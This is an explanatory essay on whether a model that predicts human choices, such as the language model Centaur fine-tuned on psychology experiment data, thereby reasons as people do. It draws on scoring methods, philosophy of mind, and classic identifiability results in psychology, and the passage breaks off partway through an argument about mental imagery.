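# Whether predicting human behaviour is the same as reasoning as humans do, and the tests that separate the two

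## The question, and the model that made it pressing

A model of human choice can forecast what people will do, and it can describe how they decide. A correct description of how someone decides should also yield good forecasts, so the two aims are easy to confuse. But a model can forecast correctly even if nothing in it corresponds to the steps the person took or the considerations that influenced them. This difference became actively disputed in 2025, when a language model further trained on about ten million human choices forecast behaviour better than nearly all the specialised models that psychologists had built to explain it.

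### One choice and three ways to reach it

Suppose a shopper has to say which of two products is better, using only the ratings of four experts. Each expert gives a product a 1 (good) or a 0 (not good). When the first expert rates two products differently, the one with the 1 is better 90 per cent of the time. For the other three experts, the figures are 80, 70 and 60 per cent.

| Expert | How often right | Product A | Product B |
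|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 1 | 1 |

The shopper chooses A. At least three strategies lead to that choice:

- Count the positive ratings. A has three and B has two.
- Weight each rating by the expert's accuracy above chance. A coin toss between two products is right half the time, so the first expert's weight is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the others get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, and B scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.
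- Follow the best expert who distinguishes the products. The first expert does, and favours A. The shopper can ignore everyone else.

Psychologists call these strategies equal weights, weighted additive and take-the-best. The task comes from Hilbig and Moshagen's *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification* (2014), in which 79 participants each made 96 such choices between fictitious products, with experts of the same accuracies. Hilbig and Moshagen warn that mere agreement between a strategy's predictions and a person's choices is "often entirely uninformative" about which strategy the person used, mostly because rival strategies predict the same choice on so many problems.

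Subtracting chance from each expert's accuracy in the weighted strategy changes some answers. If only the first expert approved of A, and only the third and fourth approved of B, adding the raw accuracies would put B ahead, by 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 to 0.9, whereas adding the accuracies above chance puts A ahead, by 0.4 to 0.3. Hilbig and Moshagen make the correction because an expert who is right half the time provides no information and should get no weight.

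People seem to differ in the strategy they use. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* examined only problems where weighting all the attributes and following the best one (take-the-best) lead to different choices. It classified between 63 and 69 per cent of participants as weighting, depending on how many attributes the options had, and the rest as using take-the-best. So two shoppers who both pick A may well do so for different reasons.

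Here, a reason for a choice means a consideration without which the person would have been less likely to make that choice. If the second expert had given A a 0, a shopper who counts approvals would have faced a tie at two each and might have taken B. A shopper who follows the best expert would still have taken A. The second expert's approval was therefore a reason only for the shopper who counts, although both shoppers chose A.

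A process account describes the steps and information a person uses to reach a choice, as each of the three strategies does on a small scale. A predictor is a model that researchers judge only by how well it forecasts what people choose. It could be just a table that lists, for every pattern of ratings, the share of earlier shoppers who took A. With data from enough shoppers, the table would forecast the next shopper's choice quite well, though it would contain no counting, weighting or ranking of experts. The question is whether a predictor that forecasts well enough, across enough different tasks, must therefore also be a process account.

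### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually ask a predictor for a probability on each option, and then look only at the probability it gave to the option the person actually took. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average, over all choices, of minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual choice)

Here N is the number of choices, and lower scores are better. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains that a score of 0 would mean perfect prediction of every human choice. A model that gave the actual choice a probability of 0.8 scores 0.223 for it, while giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.693. Confident errors are penalised heavily, so a model that gave the actual choice a probability of only 0.01 scores 4.605.

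No model should expect to reach 0, because people do not always answer the same way. Say that shoppers who see a certain pair of products take A eight times out of ten, and that nothing observable separates the eight from the two. The best available forecast is then 0.8 for A, and its average score is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500. A model that puts 0.99 on A has correctly picked the more popular product and still averages 0.929, which is worse than a coin toss. The 0.500 marks the noise ceiling, the best prediction possible for a dataset given the inconsistency of the people in it. (It is a ceiling on accuracy. On the NLL scale, where lower is better, it is a floor.)

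A noise ceiling depends on what information the forecaster may use. If a shopper's earlier choices show that she tends to follow the best expert, part of what looked like noise becomes predictable, and a model given those choices can do better than a ceiling estimated without them. This matters for the model that set off the dispute.

### How Centaur works

The model that made this question pressing is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They object that psychology's existing models each cover only one kind of task. Prospect theory, for instance, deals with how people choose between gambles but doesn't cover how they learn, plan or explore. The researchers wanted a single model for any experiment that someone can write down in ordinary language.

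The researchers began with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in very large collections of text. The team then fine-tuned Llama, meaning they continued its training on a narrower set of data.

Psych-101 is a dataset of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. The team selected experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be turned into text without losing much information, then transcribed them by hand. Each document covers one participant's whole session: the instructions, what appeared on the screen, each key the participant pressed and any outcome. In one sample transcript, the participant chooses between lottery N, which pays 4 points with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise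 nothing, and lottery U, which pays 3 points for certain, and presses U. Other experiments ask people to choose repeatedly between slot machines, say whether a letter matches the one two places back, or forecast the weather from tarot cards.

In training, the model processes each session from the beginning. At each human response, it assigns a probability to each possible response, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual one. Training thus lowers the negative log-likelihood of the human responses, the same measure the team later used to judge the model. The other words in the transcript don't count toward this measure, but the model still uses the preceding text as input, including the instructions and the participant's choice history. When Centaur predicts a person's fiftieth choice, its input includes the previous forty-nine.

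Nothing in this procedure refers to a strategy, a reason or an intermediate step. If two settings of the parameters forecast choices equally well, they receive the same training signal, even if one works as people do and the other exploits some unrelated regularity. The training does not require a human-like process, though one could still emerge because it might be the easiest way to forecast well.

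The fine-tuning itself was light. The team left Llama's own parameters frozen and added a small correction, a low-rank adapter, to every linear layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the input to the layer, Y is its output, and W is the frozen table of h × o numbers that Llama uses to turn X into Y. L₁ has h × r numbers and L₂ has r × o, and training changes only these. The constant α scales the correction. With r = 8, as in Centaur, a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs has 64 million frozen numbers and only 128,000 trainable ones. In total, the adapters amount to 0.15 per cent of the original parameters. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor, and longer training made the model overfit, meaning that it memorised its training data and predicted new cases less well. Centaur presumably handles lotteries and slot machines with mechanisms that Llama largely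 had already.

### What Centaur predicts

For comparison, Binz and colleagues took 14 cognitive and statistical models from the literature, which together cover most of the experiments. They include prospect theory, the generalized context model of how people sort things into categories, and several models of learning from reward. The team held out 10 per cent of the participants in each experiment, fitted one set of parameters per model to the rest, and then scored all the models on the held-out participants. Three further tests used a new cover story, a new task structure and a new domain, each further from the training data than the last.

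| What was new | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The figures are negative log-likelihoods. They are comparable along a row but not down a column, because the tasks differ in how many answers they offer and how predictable people's answers are.

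On new participants, Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment. Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 0.64 on the choice the person made, and the specialised models' 0.56 corresponds to about 0.57. The advantage is consistent but moderate. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread around them, is 0.18 when measured on individual choices, and values near 0.2 conventionally count as small. Llama, in the middle column, had no training on these transcripts, yet it came within 0.02 of models that psychologists had designed for such tasks and that the team had fitted to the data.

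The test of a new cover story used the two-step task. In its usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets, and asks one of two aliens for treasure. Psychologists use the task to separate people who repeat rewarded choices from people who work out which ship leads to the better planet. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, which don't appear in Psych-101's versions of the task. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than Llama and a specialised model that combines the two kinds of learning.

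The new task structure was Maggie's farm, which adds a third option to a familiar game of choosing between two sources of reward. Psych-101 includes games with two options and games with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialised model had to reuse parameters from the two-option game and scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.099 expected from guessing. Plain Llama scored 0.62 and Centaur 0.42. Much of the gap between Centaur and the specialised model in that row therefore reflects how poorly the specialised model transfers, so Centaur's lead over Llama is more informative.

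The new domain was logical reasoning, with items based on the American law school admission test. The team had deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101, although the data do include problems of probabilistic and causal reasoning. Centaur again improved on Llama. The team had no specialised model to compare, since it is unclear how to build one that generalises from such different tasks. Centaur also did better than Llama in six further experiments outside the training data, among them moral dilemmas and economic games, though in one task that requires a long sequence of decisions, its lead was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.144).

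Centaur's forecasts also helped predict how long people took to respond, which it had not been trained to do. People tend to respond more slowly when the choice is more open. Across nearly four million response times, a statistical model using the uncertainty in Centaur's forecasts accounted for 87 per cent of the variance, compared with 75 per cent using Llama's and 77 per cent using the specialised models'.

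The usual ways of estimating the noise ceiling, the best score a model should be able to reach, assume that each answer is independent of the ones before. This is false of most experiments in Psych-101, so the team could estimate the ceiling for only two: a large set of choices between gambles, and a study of choices between money now and money later. Centaur scored substantially above the estimated ceiling in both. It could do so because it reads the choice history, and patterns in a person's earlier answers help to predict the next. When the team had Centaur predict each answer without that history, its performance fell to roughly half of the estimated ceiling, level with the specialised models. In these two experiments, at least, Centaur's lead over the specialised models seems to come from its access to the person's earlier answers. A specialised model with one set of parameters for everybody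 has much less opportunity to adapt to the individual.

### What its makers claimed

The *Nature* paper makes large claims, but they are mostly about prediction. Binz and colleagues say that Centaur "can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", and that its internal states match recordings of human brain activity better after fine-tuning than before. They call it "a foundation model of human cognition" (a foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses). The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), called it "the first" such model, but the published version dropped those words.

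Centaur's developers describe a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step towards a unified theory of the mind, and they leave it to future research to "translate this domain-general computational model into a unified theory of human cognition". They do not say that Centaur reaches its answers by the steps people take. They suggest examining its internal workings for hypotheses about how people process information, which experiments on people would then have to confirm. The phrase "capture human cognition" is less careful, because it is easily read as a claim about process. Critics dispute that the scores support any such claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition".

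### How things stand in 2026

Predicting new participants in familiar experiments does not require a model as large as Centaur. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. With a larger adapter than Centaur's, a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times as big. The eight models they could compare directly all scored between 0.509 and 0.537, which may reflect a limit on performance. On eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, the scores of the same eight models varied more, from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better.

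Larger models therefore transfer better, meaning that they predict more accurately in situations unlike those they were fitted to, but they improve little on familiar ones. Oh and Gobet write that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated" and conclude that they are useful mainly for estimating the noise ceiling, which is how much of the behaviour in an experiment anyone could predict. This shows how much room a process account still has to improve. They trust these estimates for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 and regard them as unvalidated elsewhere.

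Other groups have pursued broader aims. Chiron, the model in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), forecasts individual behaviour, measures psychological traits and simulates whole populations.

Centaur's makers have worked with many other laboratories to build a larger dataset, Psych-201. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces the dataset, which holds 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants, about three and a half times as many people as Psych-101. It includes Psych-101 and adds areas such as language and moral judgement, as well as studies of children and comparisons between cultures. In one experiment, people see compounds like "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and say whether each is an English word.

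They used the new data to test which language models predict people best. A base model has only learned to predict text. To make the assistants that the public uses, developers give a base model further training, called post-training, in following instructions, reasoning step by step or handling images. Across three families of models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo), the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison, a result that goes against common practice. The average decline, again as Cohen's d, was 0.11 for instruction training, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for image training.

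These effects are small but very consistent, and they are growing. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that the average loss is greatest in experiments on language, at 0.18, followed by reasoning at 0.12, and is only 0.06 in economic games.

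Overconfidence cannot be the whole reason that assistants predict people less well than base models. A model that puts 0.99 on the popular option scores badly on negative log-likelihood, as the shoppers example showed, even if it has the right option. Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model's favoured option was the one people chose, a measure that overconfidence does not affect, and the post-trained models did worse on that too. They conjecture, plausibly, that human decisions run on heuristics and biases, which base models pick up from text and which training for correct answers then overwrites. If they are right, the models with the most training in explicit reasoning lose some of their ability to forecast people because they reason more correctly than people do.

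Giving a model facts about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, barely changed how well it predicted individuals, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Further training on human choices did help. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better by an average d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. Post-training can therefore improve prediction, depending on what the training rewards.

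## What it would mean for a model to reason as people do

The claim that a model reasons as people do can mean at least four things. The model might make the same choices as people, solve the same problem, follow the same procedure, or choose for the same reasons. Each claim needs different evidence, and some of the disagreement over Centaur arises because its defenders and critics are arguing about different claims.

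### Choices, problems, procedures and reasons

Negative log-likelihood tests the claim that a model matches people's choices. Even this claim must specify which problems it covers, because matching people on the problems experimenters set shows much less than matching them on every problem they could have faced. Centaur's scores support the claim for the problems experimenters set, including a few tasks outside its training data.

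The claim about problems comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) separated three levels at which one can study anything that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the computational level as the abstract problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, the algorithmic level as the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level as the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which adds at the computational level, might use decimal or binary digits at the algorithmic level, and might consist of gears or transistors at the implementation level. Marr thought that early AI research had neglected "the distinction between what a program did and how it did it" (quoted in Cooper and Peebles, 2015).

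Whether solving the same problem requires more than making the same choices depends on how the computational level is defined. Love (2015) describes it as a list of input–output relationships that specify which decision people will make given each stimulus. On that reading, a model that matched people everywhere would solve the same problem by definition. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* describes the level as specifying a system's goal or function, and on that reading Centaur and the shopper are solving different problems. The shopper is trying to find the better product, while Centaur was trained to predict which product she would name, even when she was wrong. *Not Even Wrong* similarly objects that Centaur performs only one task, estimating the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that it appears general because 160 experiments were translated into text.

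Translating an experiment into text may change the task. In the go/no-go task, people must quickly press a key when they see one colour and hold back when they see another, whereas Centaur receives a sentence naming the colour. *Not Even Wrong* points out that nobody has given people the text version, so nobody knows whether they would behave the same way in both. If they wouldn't, Centaur matches the behaviour of people who were doing a different task.

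The claim about procedure corresponds to Marr's algorithmic level. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Psychological Explanation* (1968), and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), distinguished weak equivalence, where two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strong equivalence, where they also use the same procedure. A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil both give 408 for 17 × 24, but the person, unlike the calculator, takes much longer as the numbers get longer and sometimes forgets to carry a digit.

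Whether two systems are strongly equivalent depends on how finely one describes their procedures, because any two systems differ when described in enough detail and match when described coarsely enough. Pylyshyn proposed comparing them in terms of the mind's basic operations and checking whether the time and memory each system needs vary in the same way across problems.

Two people can have the same reasons for a choice but reach it by different steps. The shopper who follows the best expert who distinguishes the products makes the same choice, on every possible pair, as one who adds up the experts' ratings using the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so the first expert to distinguish the products always decides which total is higher. Changing any rating therefore changes both shoppers' choices or neither. The same considerations make a difference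 to both, although one stops at the first expert who distinguishes the products and the other does arithmetic on all four ratings.

Conversely, two people can follow the same procedure for different reasons. Two shoppers might both go through the attributes in order of importance and stop at the first that distinguishes the products, but one might start with the best expert's rating and the other with the price.

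### Representing a reason and acting on one

A biographer may know that her subject turned down three posts out of loyalty to an old colleague, and correctly predict that he will turn down a fourth. She understands his reason, but it gives her no reason to turn anything down herself. A model could likewise represent a person's reasons without acting on them.

Suppose Centaur is predicting the choices of a shopper who follows the best expert. If it has picked up her habit, another expert's rating should hardly affect its forecast whenever the best expert gives the products different ratings. If the shopper instead counts how many experts approve of each product, that other rating should matter. But Centaur would use it to predict her choice, whereas she uses it to judge which product is better. A model could respond to everything that influenced a person, and to the right degree, and still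 only be predicting the person's choice, as a biographer might, without judging the products itself.

A model that accurately represents people's reasons may be enough for a psychologist who wants to know why they choose as they do, whether or not the model has reasons of its own. The difference between representing reasons and having them matters more when a model makes decisions on a person's behalf, because it can describe a consideration accurately and still give it no weight when it acts.

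### Whether predicting a reasoner takes reasoning

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how people predict one another. On one account, people apply a largely unconscious theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, much as an astronomer applies a theory to planets. They can do this without reproducing the other person's reasoning. On the other account, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each put forward in 1986, people use their own minds as a model. They imagine being in the other person's position, decide as they ordinarily would but from the pretended beliefs and desires, and attribute the decision to the other person instead of acting on it.

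Simulation is a good explanation of how people predict each other's arithmetic. If you ask someone what a careful person will answer to 17 × 24, she will work out the product and predict 408. She can already multiply, so it would be odd for her to have a separate theory of how other people do it. Heal argued that much the same holds for thinking in general, because almost anything can be relevant to almost any question. A theory of what people will find relevant would therefore have to be about as rich as the ability to think.

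The errors people make in predicting each other favour the view that they rely on a theory of behaviour rather than on simulation. People want far more money for a lottery ticket they picked themselves than for one somebody handed them. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols pointed out that people who only hear about the situation don't expect this difference, though their own minds should produce it if they were simulating the ticket holders. Defenders of simulation reply that hearing about a ticket is a poor substitute for holding one, so the simulation may have started from the wrong inputs. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, since a defender can blame any failed prediction on the inputs.

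Either account could describe a language model, perhaps on different tasks, but they suggest different effects of training. If a model predicts people by running its own reasoning, making that reasoning more correct should make it worse at predicting people who reason badly. A model that applies learned regularities about people need not get worse. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports that reasoning training slightly worsens predictions, which fits the simulation account. This is weak evidence, because training on images also worsened predictions, and any further training might overwrite regularities the model had already learned.

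When people get the right answer by working it out, predicting their answer probably takes some reasoning, because the predictor needs the right answer too. But the predictor may work it out differently. Even on the simulation account, a predictor who reasons exactly as the other person does is only pretending to have that person's reasons.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives the best-known argument that behaviour cannot settle these questions. He defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every situation, including those they never meet, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

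In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block argues against a refined version of the test. He removes the judge because he thinks judges are both too easy to fool and too quick to dismiss an intelligent machine with an odd style. In this version, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type.

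He then imagines a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. Its programmers write out every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always responds sensibly. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has, and types the next line. Its replies are sensible because the programmers did the thinking in advance.

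Block allows that an intelligent being may work differently from humans. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. Calling them unintelligent for that reason, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". He concludes only that some ways of producing intelligent behaviour don't count as intelligence.

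Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. If he is right, the example does not show that two systems could behave alike in every respect while only one of them thinks.

A more common reply is that the table would be impossibly large. Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. That is fair for his purpose, but Centaur is an actual model, so size matters a great deal in judging whether it works like a lookup table.

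In a task with fifty choices between two options, there are 2⁴⁹ possible choice histories before the last choice, or about 563 trillion, even without counting different outcomes. Centaur has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or about 1.1 trillion bits, so it could not store one entry for each history in even this one task. It might still memorise the choices it trained on. *Not Even Wrong* counts about 7,000 parameters for each of those choices, but this overstates the problem because fine-tuning changed only 0.15 per cent of the parameters, or about ten per choice. Memorising some people's choices also would not by itself explain accurate forecasts of other people's.

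A predictor as compact as Centaur must therefore use regularities in how people choose. This rules out Block's table, but the regularity could still be the person's own procedure, a different procedure with the same results, or something as superficial as a tendency to press the same key twice. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 illustrate the second possibility, since they take up almost no space and perfectly predict a shopper who has never added anything up.

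### Whether reasons are anything more than good predictions

The idea that a reason must make a difference to a choice comes largely from Donald Davidson, who argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. Many philosophers before him thought that giving someone's reason only showed why the action made sense to that person, and did not identify a cause. Davidson objected that someone may have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". For example, a man whose aunt is lonely has a good reason to visit her, but he may go because he needs money. Both reasons make sense of the visit, but on Davidson's view only the need for money caused it.

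Davidson's view is still the dominant one, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, though some philosophers hold that explaining an action by its purpose is not a causal explanation at all. This matters for testing a model because, on Davidson's view, a list of considerations that would justify a choice doesn't show which of them produced it, however well the list fits.

Causation is not enough either. In a later essay, Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused this and would have explained it as an action, but he did not loosen his grip for that reason, or even intentionally. Davidson had hoped to say exactly what else is needed, but in the introduction to *Essays on Actions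 and Events* (2001) he admits that his early optimism was misplaced. The same difficulty affects experiments on models. If changing a consideration changes a model's output, the consideration influenced the output, but it may not have done so as a reason.

Davidson also came to hold that the reason with the strongest causal effect need not be the one the person thinks best. For example, someone who judges that she should save money but spends it anyway acts on the reason she considers weaker.

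The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. For example, one can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. Dennett held that this is the only sense in which anything has beliefs and desires, so there is no further fact about whether the system really has them.

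Dennett's criterion preserves the difference between predicting people and reasoning as they do, because it applies to the system that someone is predicting. Centaur's success in predicting shoppers therefore shows nothing about what Centaur itself believes or wants. We could credit Centaur with wanting good products only if assuming that it did helped us predict Centaur's behaviour better. We would probably predict it better by assuming that it was trying to guess the participant's next answer.

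Dennett's criterion also covers situations that never arose. On his view, two shoppers who both chose A differ if a change in the second expert's rating would have changed only one of their choices. He rejected the idea that beliefs must correspond to separate internal states, but he never denied that there are facts about mechanism. His view therefore makes a system's reasons depend on its whole pattern of possible behaviour, but leaves open which procedure the system uses.

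Dennett also imagined Martians who predict everything people do by calculating the movements of their particles. He thought they would miss a real pattern that is visible to anyone who thinks of people as having beliefs and desires. So although he ties belief closely to prediction, he thought that a perfect predictor could lack an account of people's reasons.

Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that one should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. A theory that assumes he calculates those paths will predict his shots well, even though he doesn't calculate them.

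The force of Friedman's argument depends on what the theory is meant to explain. If it is only meant to explain people's choices in familiar situations, the process may not matter. But psychologists also want to know how long people take, which mistakes they make, and what they would do if the situation changed. The billiard theory would wrongly predict that a player who had never seen a sloping table could adjust to it at once, as someone who really knew the formulas could. A false account of the process therefore often leads to false predictions eventually. But a model built on a hypothesis about process doesn't always do better in new situations. On Maggie's farm, the task with three options, Centaur did far better than the specialised model.

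### The case for prediction, and the case against Centaur

In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), the psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that psychology had focused so heavily on explaining behaviour that it had produced many intricate theories with little ability to predict it. Researchers often fit a model and judge it on the same data, so a model can score well by fitting noise. Testing models on new data would correct this. Yarkoni and Westfall expected that a greater emphasis on prediction would eventually improve understanding too.

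In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed combining explanation and prediction. They distinguished studies that estimate the effect of a particular factor from studies that forecast outcomes, and studies limited to conditions like those in their data from studies of conditions that someone has changed. They found that researchers most neglected forecasting outcomes under changed conditions. This is harder than predicting how new participants will behave in old experiments, and it makes testing a predictor more like testing an explanation.

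These are strong arguments that psychology's theories should predict behaviour, but it does not follow that any model that predicts behaviour is a theory. When Centaur appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Carl Zimmer of *The New York Times* (2025), "The goal is not prediction. The goal is understanding." Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, agreed that it did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories.

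Other researchers think that AI models can be scientific models of the mind under the right conditions. Frank and Goodman (2026) stress in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence* that current models can work on much the same material that people see or read, whereas older models needed a researcher to reduce each situation to a few numbers. They propose training models on about as much data as a person receives and testing them with careful experiments.

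Centaur does not meet the condition on training, because it started from Llama, a large language model, and such models need orders of magnitude more data than people do, according to the notes to a *Many Minds* episode with Frank and Lupyan (2026). Frank and Goodman's argument better supports models like those of the BabyLM project, which limits training to a more human amount of language. Such a model can show whether a certain ability is learnable from the experience a person has, which Centaur cannot show however well it predicts behaviour.

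In *Are language models models?*, Resnik uses Marr's levels to reject more broadly the claim that language models can serve as models of the mind. He argues that it is clearly false at the level of implementation, poorly motivated at the level of algorithms and representations, and problematic even at the computational level. He considers language models good candidates for tools.

*Not Even Wrong* mainly argues that a theory of cognition must be based on mechanisms, and that Centaur proposes none. Cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, by contrast, are computer models that use one fixed set of mechanisms for memory, learning and decision across many tasks. No theory of this kind allows memories to become more available as time passes, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur's method could fit data showing either.

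*Not Even Wrong* also questions what anyone would learn if Centaur predicted badly, since the fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning, the network design or any of the 70 billion parameters, and none of these expresses a claim about cognition. The title is the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for ideas too vague to be false.

The objection that Centaur doesn't rule anything out is weaker than it looks. Although the same training method could fit human data or quite inhuman data, the finished Centaur has fixed parameters and gives a definite probability to every choice. It can therefore be wrong, and Bowers and colleagues, among others, have looked for cases where it is. *Not Even Wrong* separates the trained model from the process that created it when discussing whether Centaur can learn, and it should have done so here as well. A more serious problem is that Centaur's failures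 don't point to a specific assumption that researchers could revise, whereas a failure of prospect theory lets them ask whether people really weigh losses and probabilities as the theory assumes.

The argument from mechanism also proves less than *Not Even Wrong* concludes. It shows that Centaur is not itself a theory of cognition, but it doesn't rule out using Centaur to develop one. Binz and colleagues hope to find mechanisms inside the model and then test them on people. Whether the model contains such mechanisms is an empirical question.

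*Not Even Wrong* is more persuasive on the evidence from brain scans. To compare Centaur with the brain, the team fitted a separate statistical model for each participant and brain region to predict brain activity from Centaur's internal states. A good match could arise just because both the brain and Centaur carry information about the task. They would then be similar at Marr's computational level, but the match would not show whether they use the same steps.

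Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, think that matching behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for a model to explain cognition. They count it in Centaur's favour that it covers so many experiments, since a broad match is harder to get by chance. But they add that a model can be compared with people only after someone decides which of its outputs corresponds to which human measurement, an assumption they call a linking hypothesis. For Centaur, the probability of a response stands for the person's tendency to choose it, and the uncertainty of the forecast stands for the time the person takes. A model can match people well under one linking hypothesis and poorly under another. It can also score well overall but fail on the few comparisons that an experiment was designed to make, which are the ones that distinguish between explanations.

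## Why matching choices cannot settle the matter

In the 1960s and 1970s, long before language models, psychologists found that very different accounts of a mental process could predict the same answers and response times.

### Searching memory one item at a time or all at once

In a memory-search experiment, a person holds a few digits in mind, sees another digit, and says whether it was among them. Saul Sternberg found in 1966 that response times rise in almost a straight line with the number of digits held in mind. He took this as evidence of serial processing, in which people check the digits one at a time, so each extra digit adds the same delay. Many psychologists assumed that parallel processing, in which people check all the digits at once, would take the same time however many digits there were.

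Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why both the conclusion and the assumption are mistaken. Suppose that checking one digit takes 40 milliseconds on average, with some random variation. The average times to check every digit are then as follows (the figures are illustrative):

| Digits | Serial | Parallel, each at full speed | Parallel, sharing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
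| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 73 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 | 83 | 160 |

When every check runs at full speed, the total time still rises with the number of checks, because the person has to wait for the slowest one, and the slowest of four usually takes longer than the slowest of two. But this model predicts that the rise levels off, so Sternberg could rule it out.

He could not rule out the model in the last column, where the checks share a fixed capacity. With four digits, each check runs at a quarter of full speed, and when one finishes, the other three each speed up to a third. If a single check at full speed finishes at the rate v, then k simultaneous checks each finish at the rate v/k, for a combined rate of k × v/k = v, the same as in the serial model. If the chance that a check finishes in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has been running, the two models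 predict the same average and spread of response times.

Townsend showed in the early 1970s that serial and parallel models could each reproduce the other's straight line, and he and Dirk Vorberg later proved such equivalences for wide classes of models. A rising line shows only that capacity is limited, while a flat line strongly suggests parallel processing. Townsend complained that researchers still took rising lines as evidence of serial processing, some because it seemed simpler, and that this convention was becoming accepted as fact. Two decades later, *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) still called the two kinds of model "shockingly hard to tell apart", although it also described experiments that can distinguish them.

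Centaur's forecasts help predict response times as well as choices. But if two models with opposite architectures can predict identical times, a good match on times doesn't show which steps a person took, or in what order.

### Pictures and descriptions in the head

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued more generally that behaviour alone could not settle a debate among psychologists about mental images. They disagreed about whether people store an image as something like a picture (an array of points) or as propositions (abstract statements about what is where).

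He divided any such theory into three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, transformation (T) changes that representation, and decoding (D) turns the result into a response. The theory therefore predicts the response D(T(E(S))).

Now take a second kind of representation, and a translation f that turns each representation of the first kind into one of the second. The translation must preserve every distinction, so that a reverse translation f⁻¹ can recover the original. One can then build a second theory:

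- E\* = encode with E, then apply f
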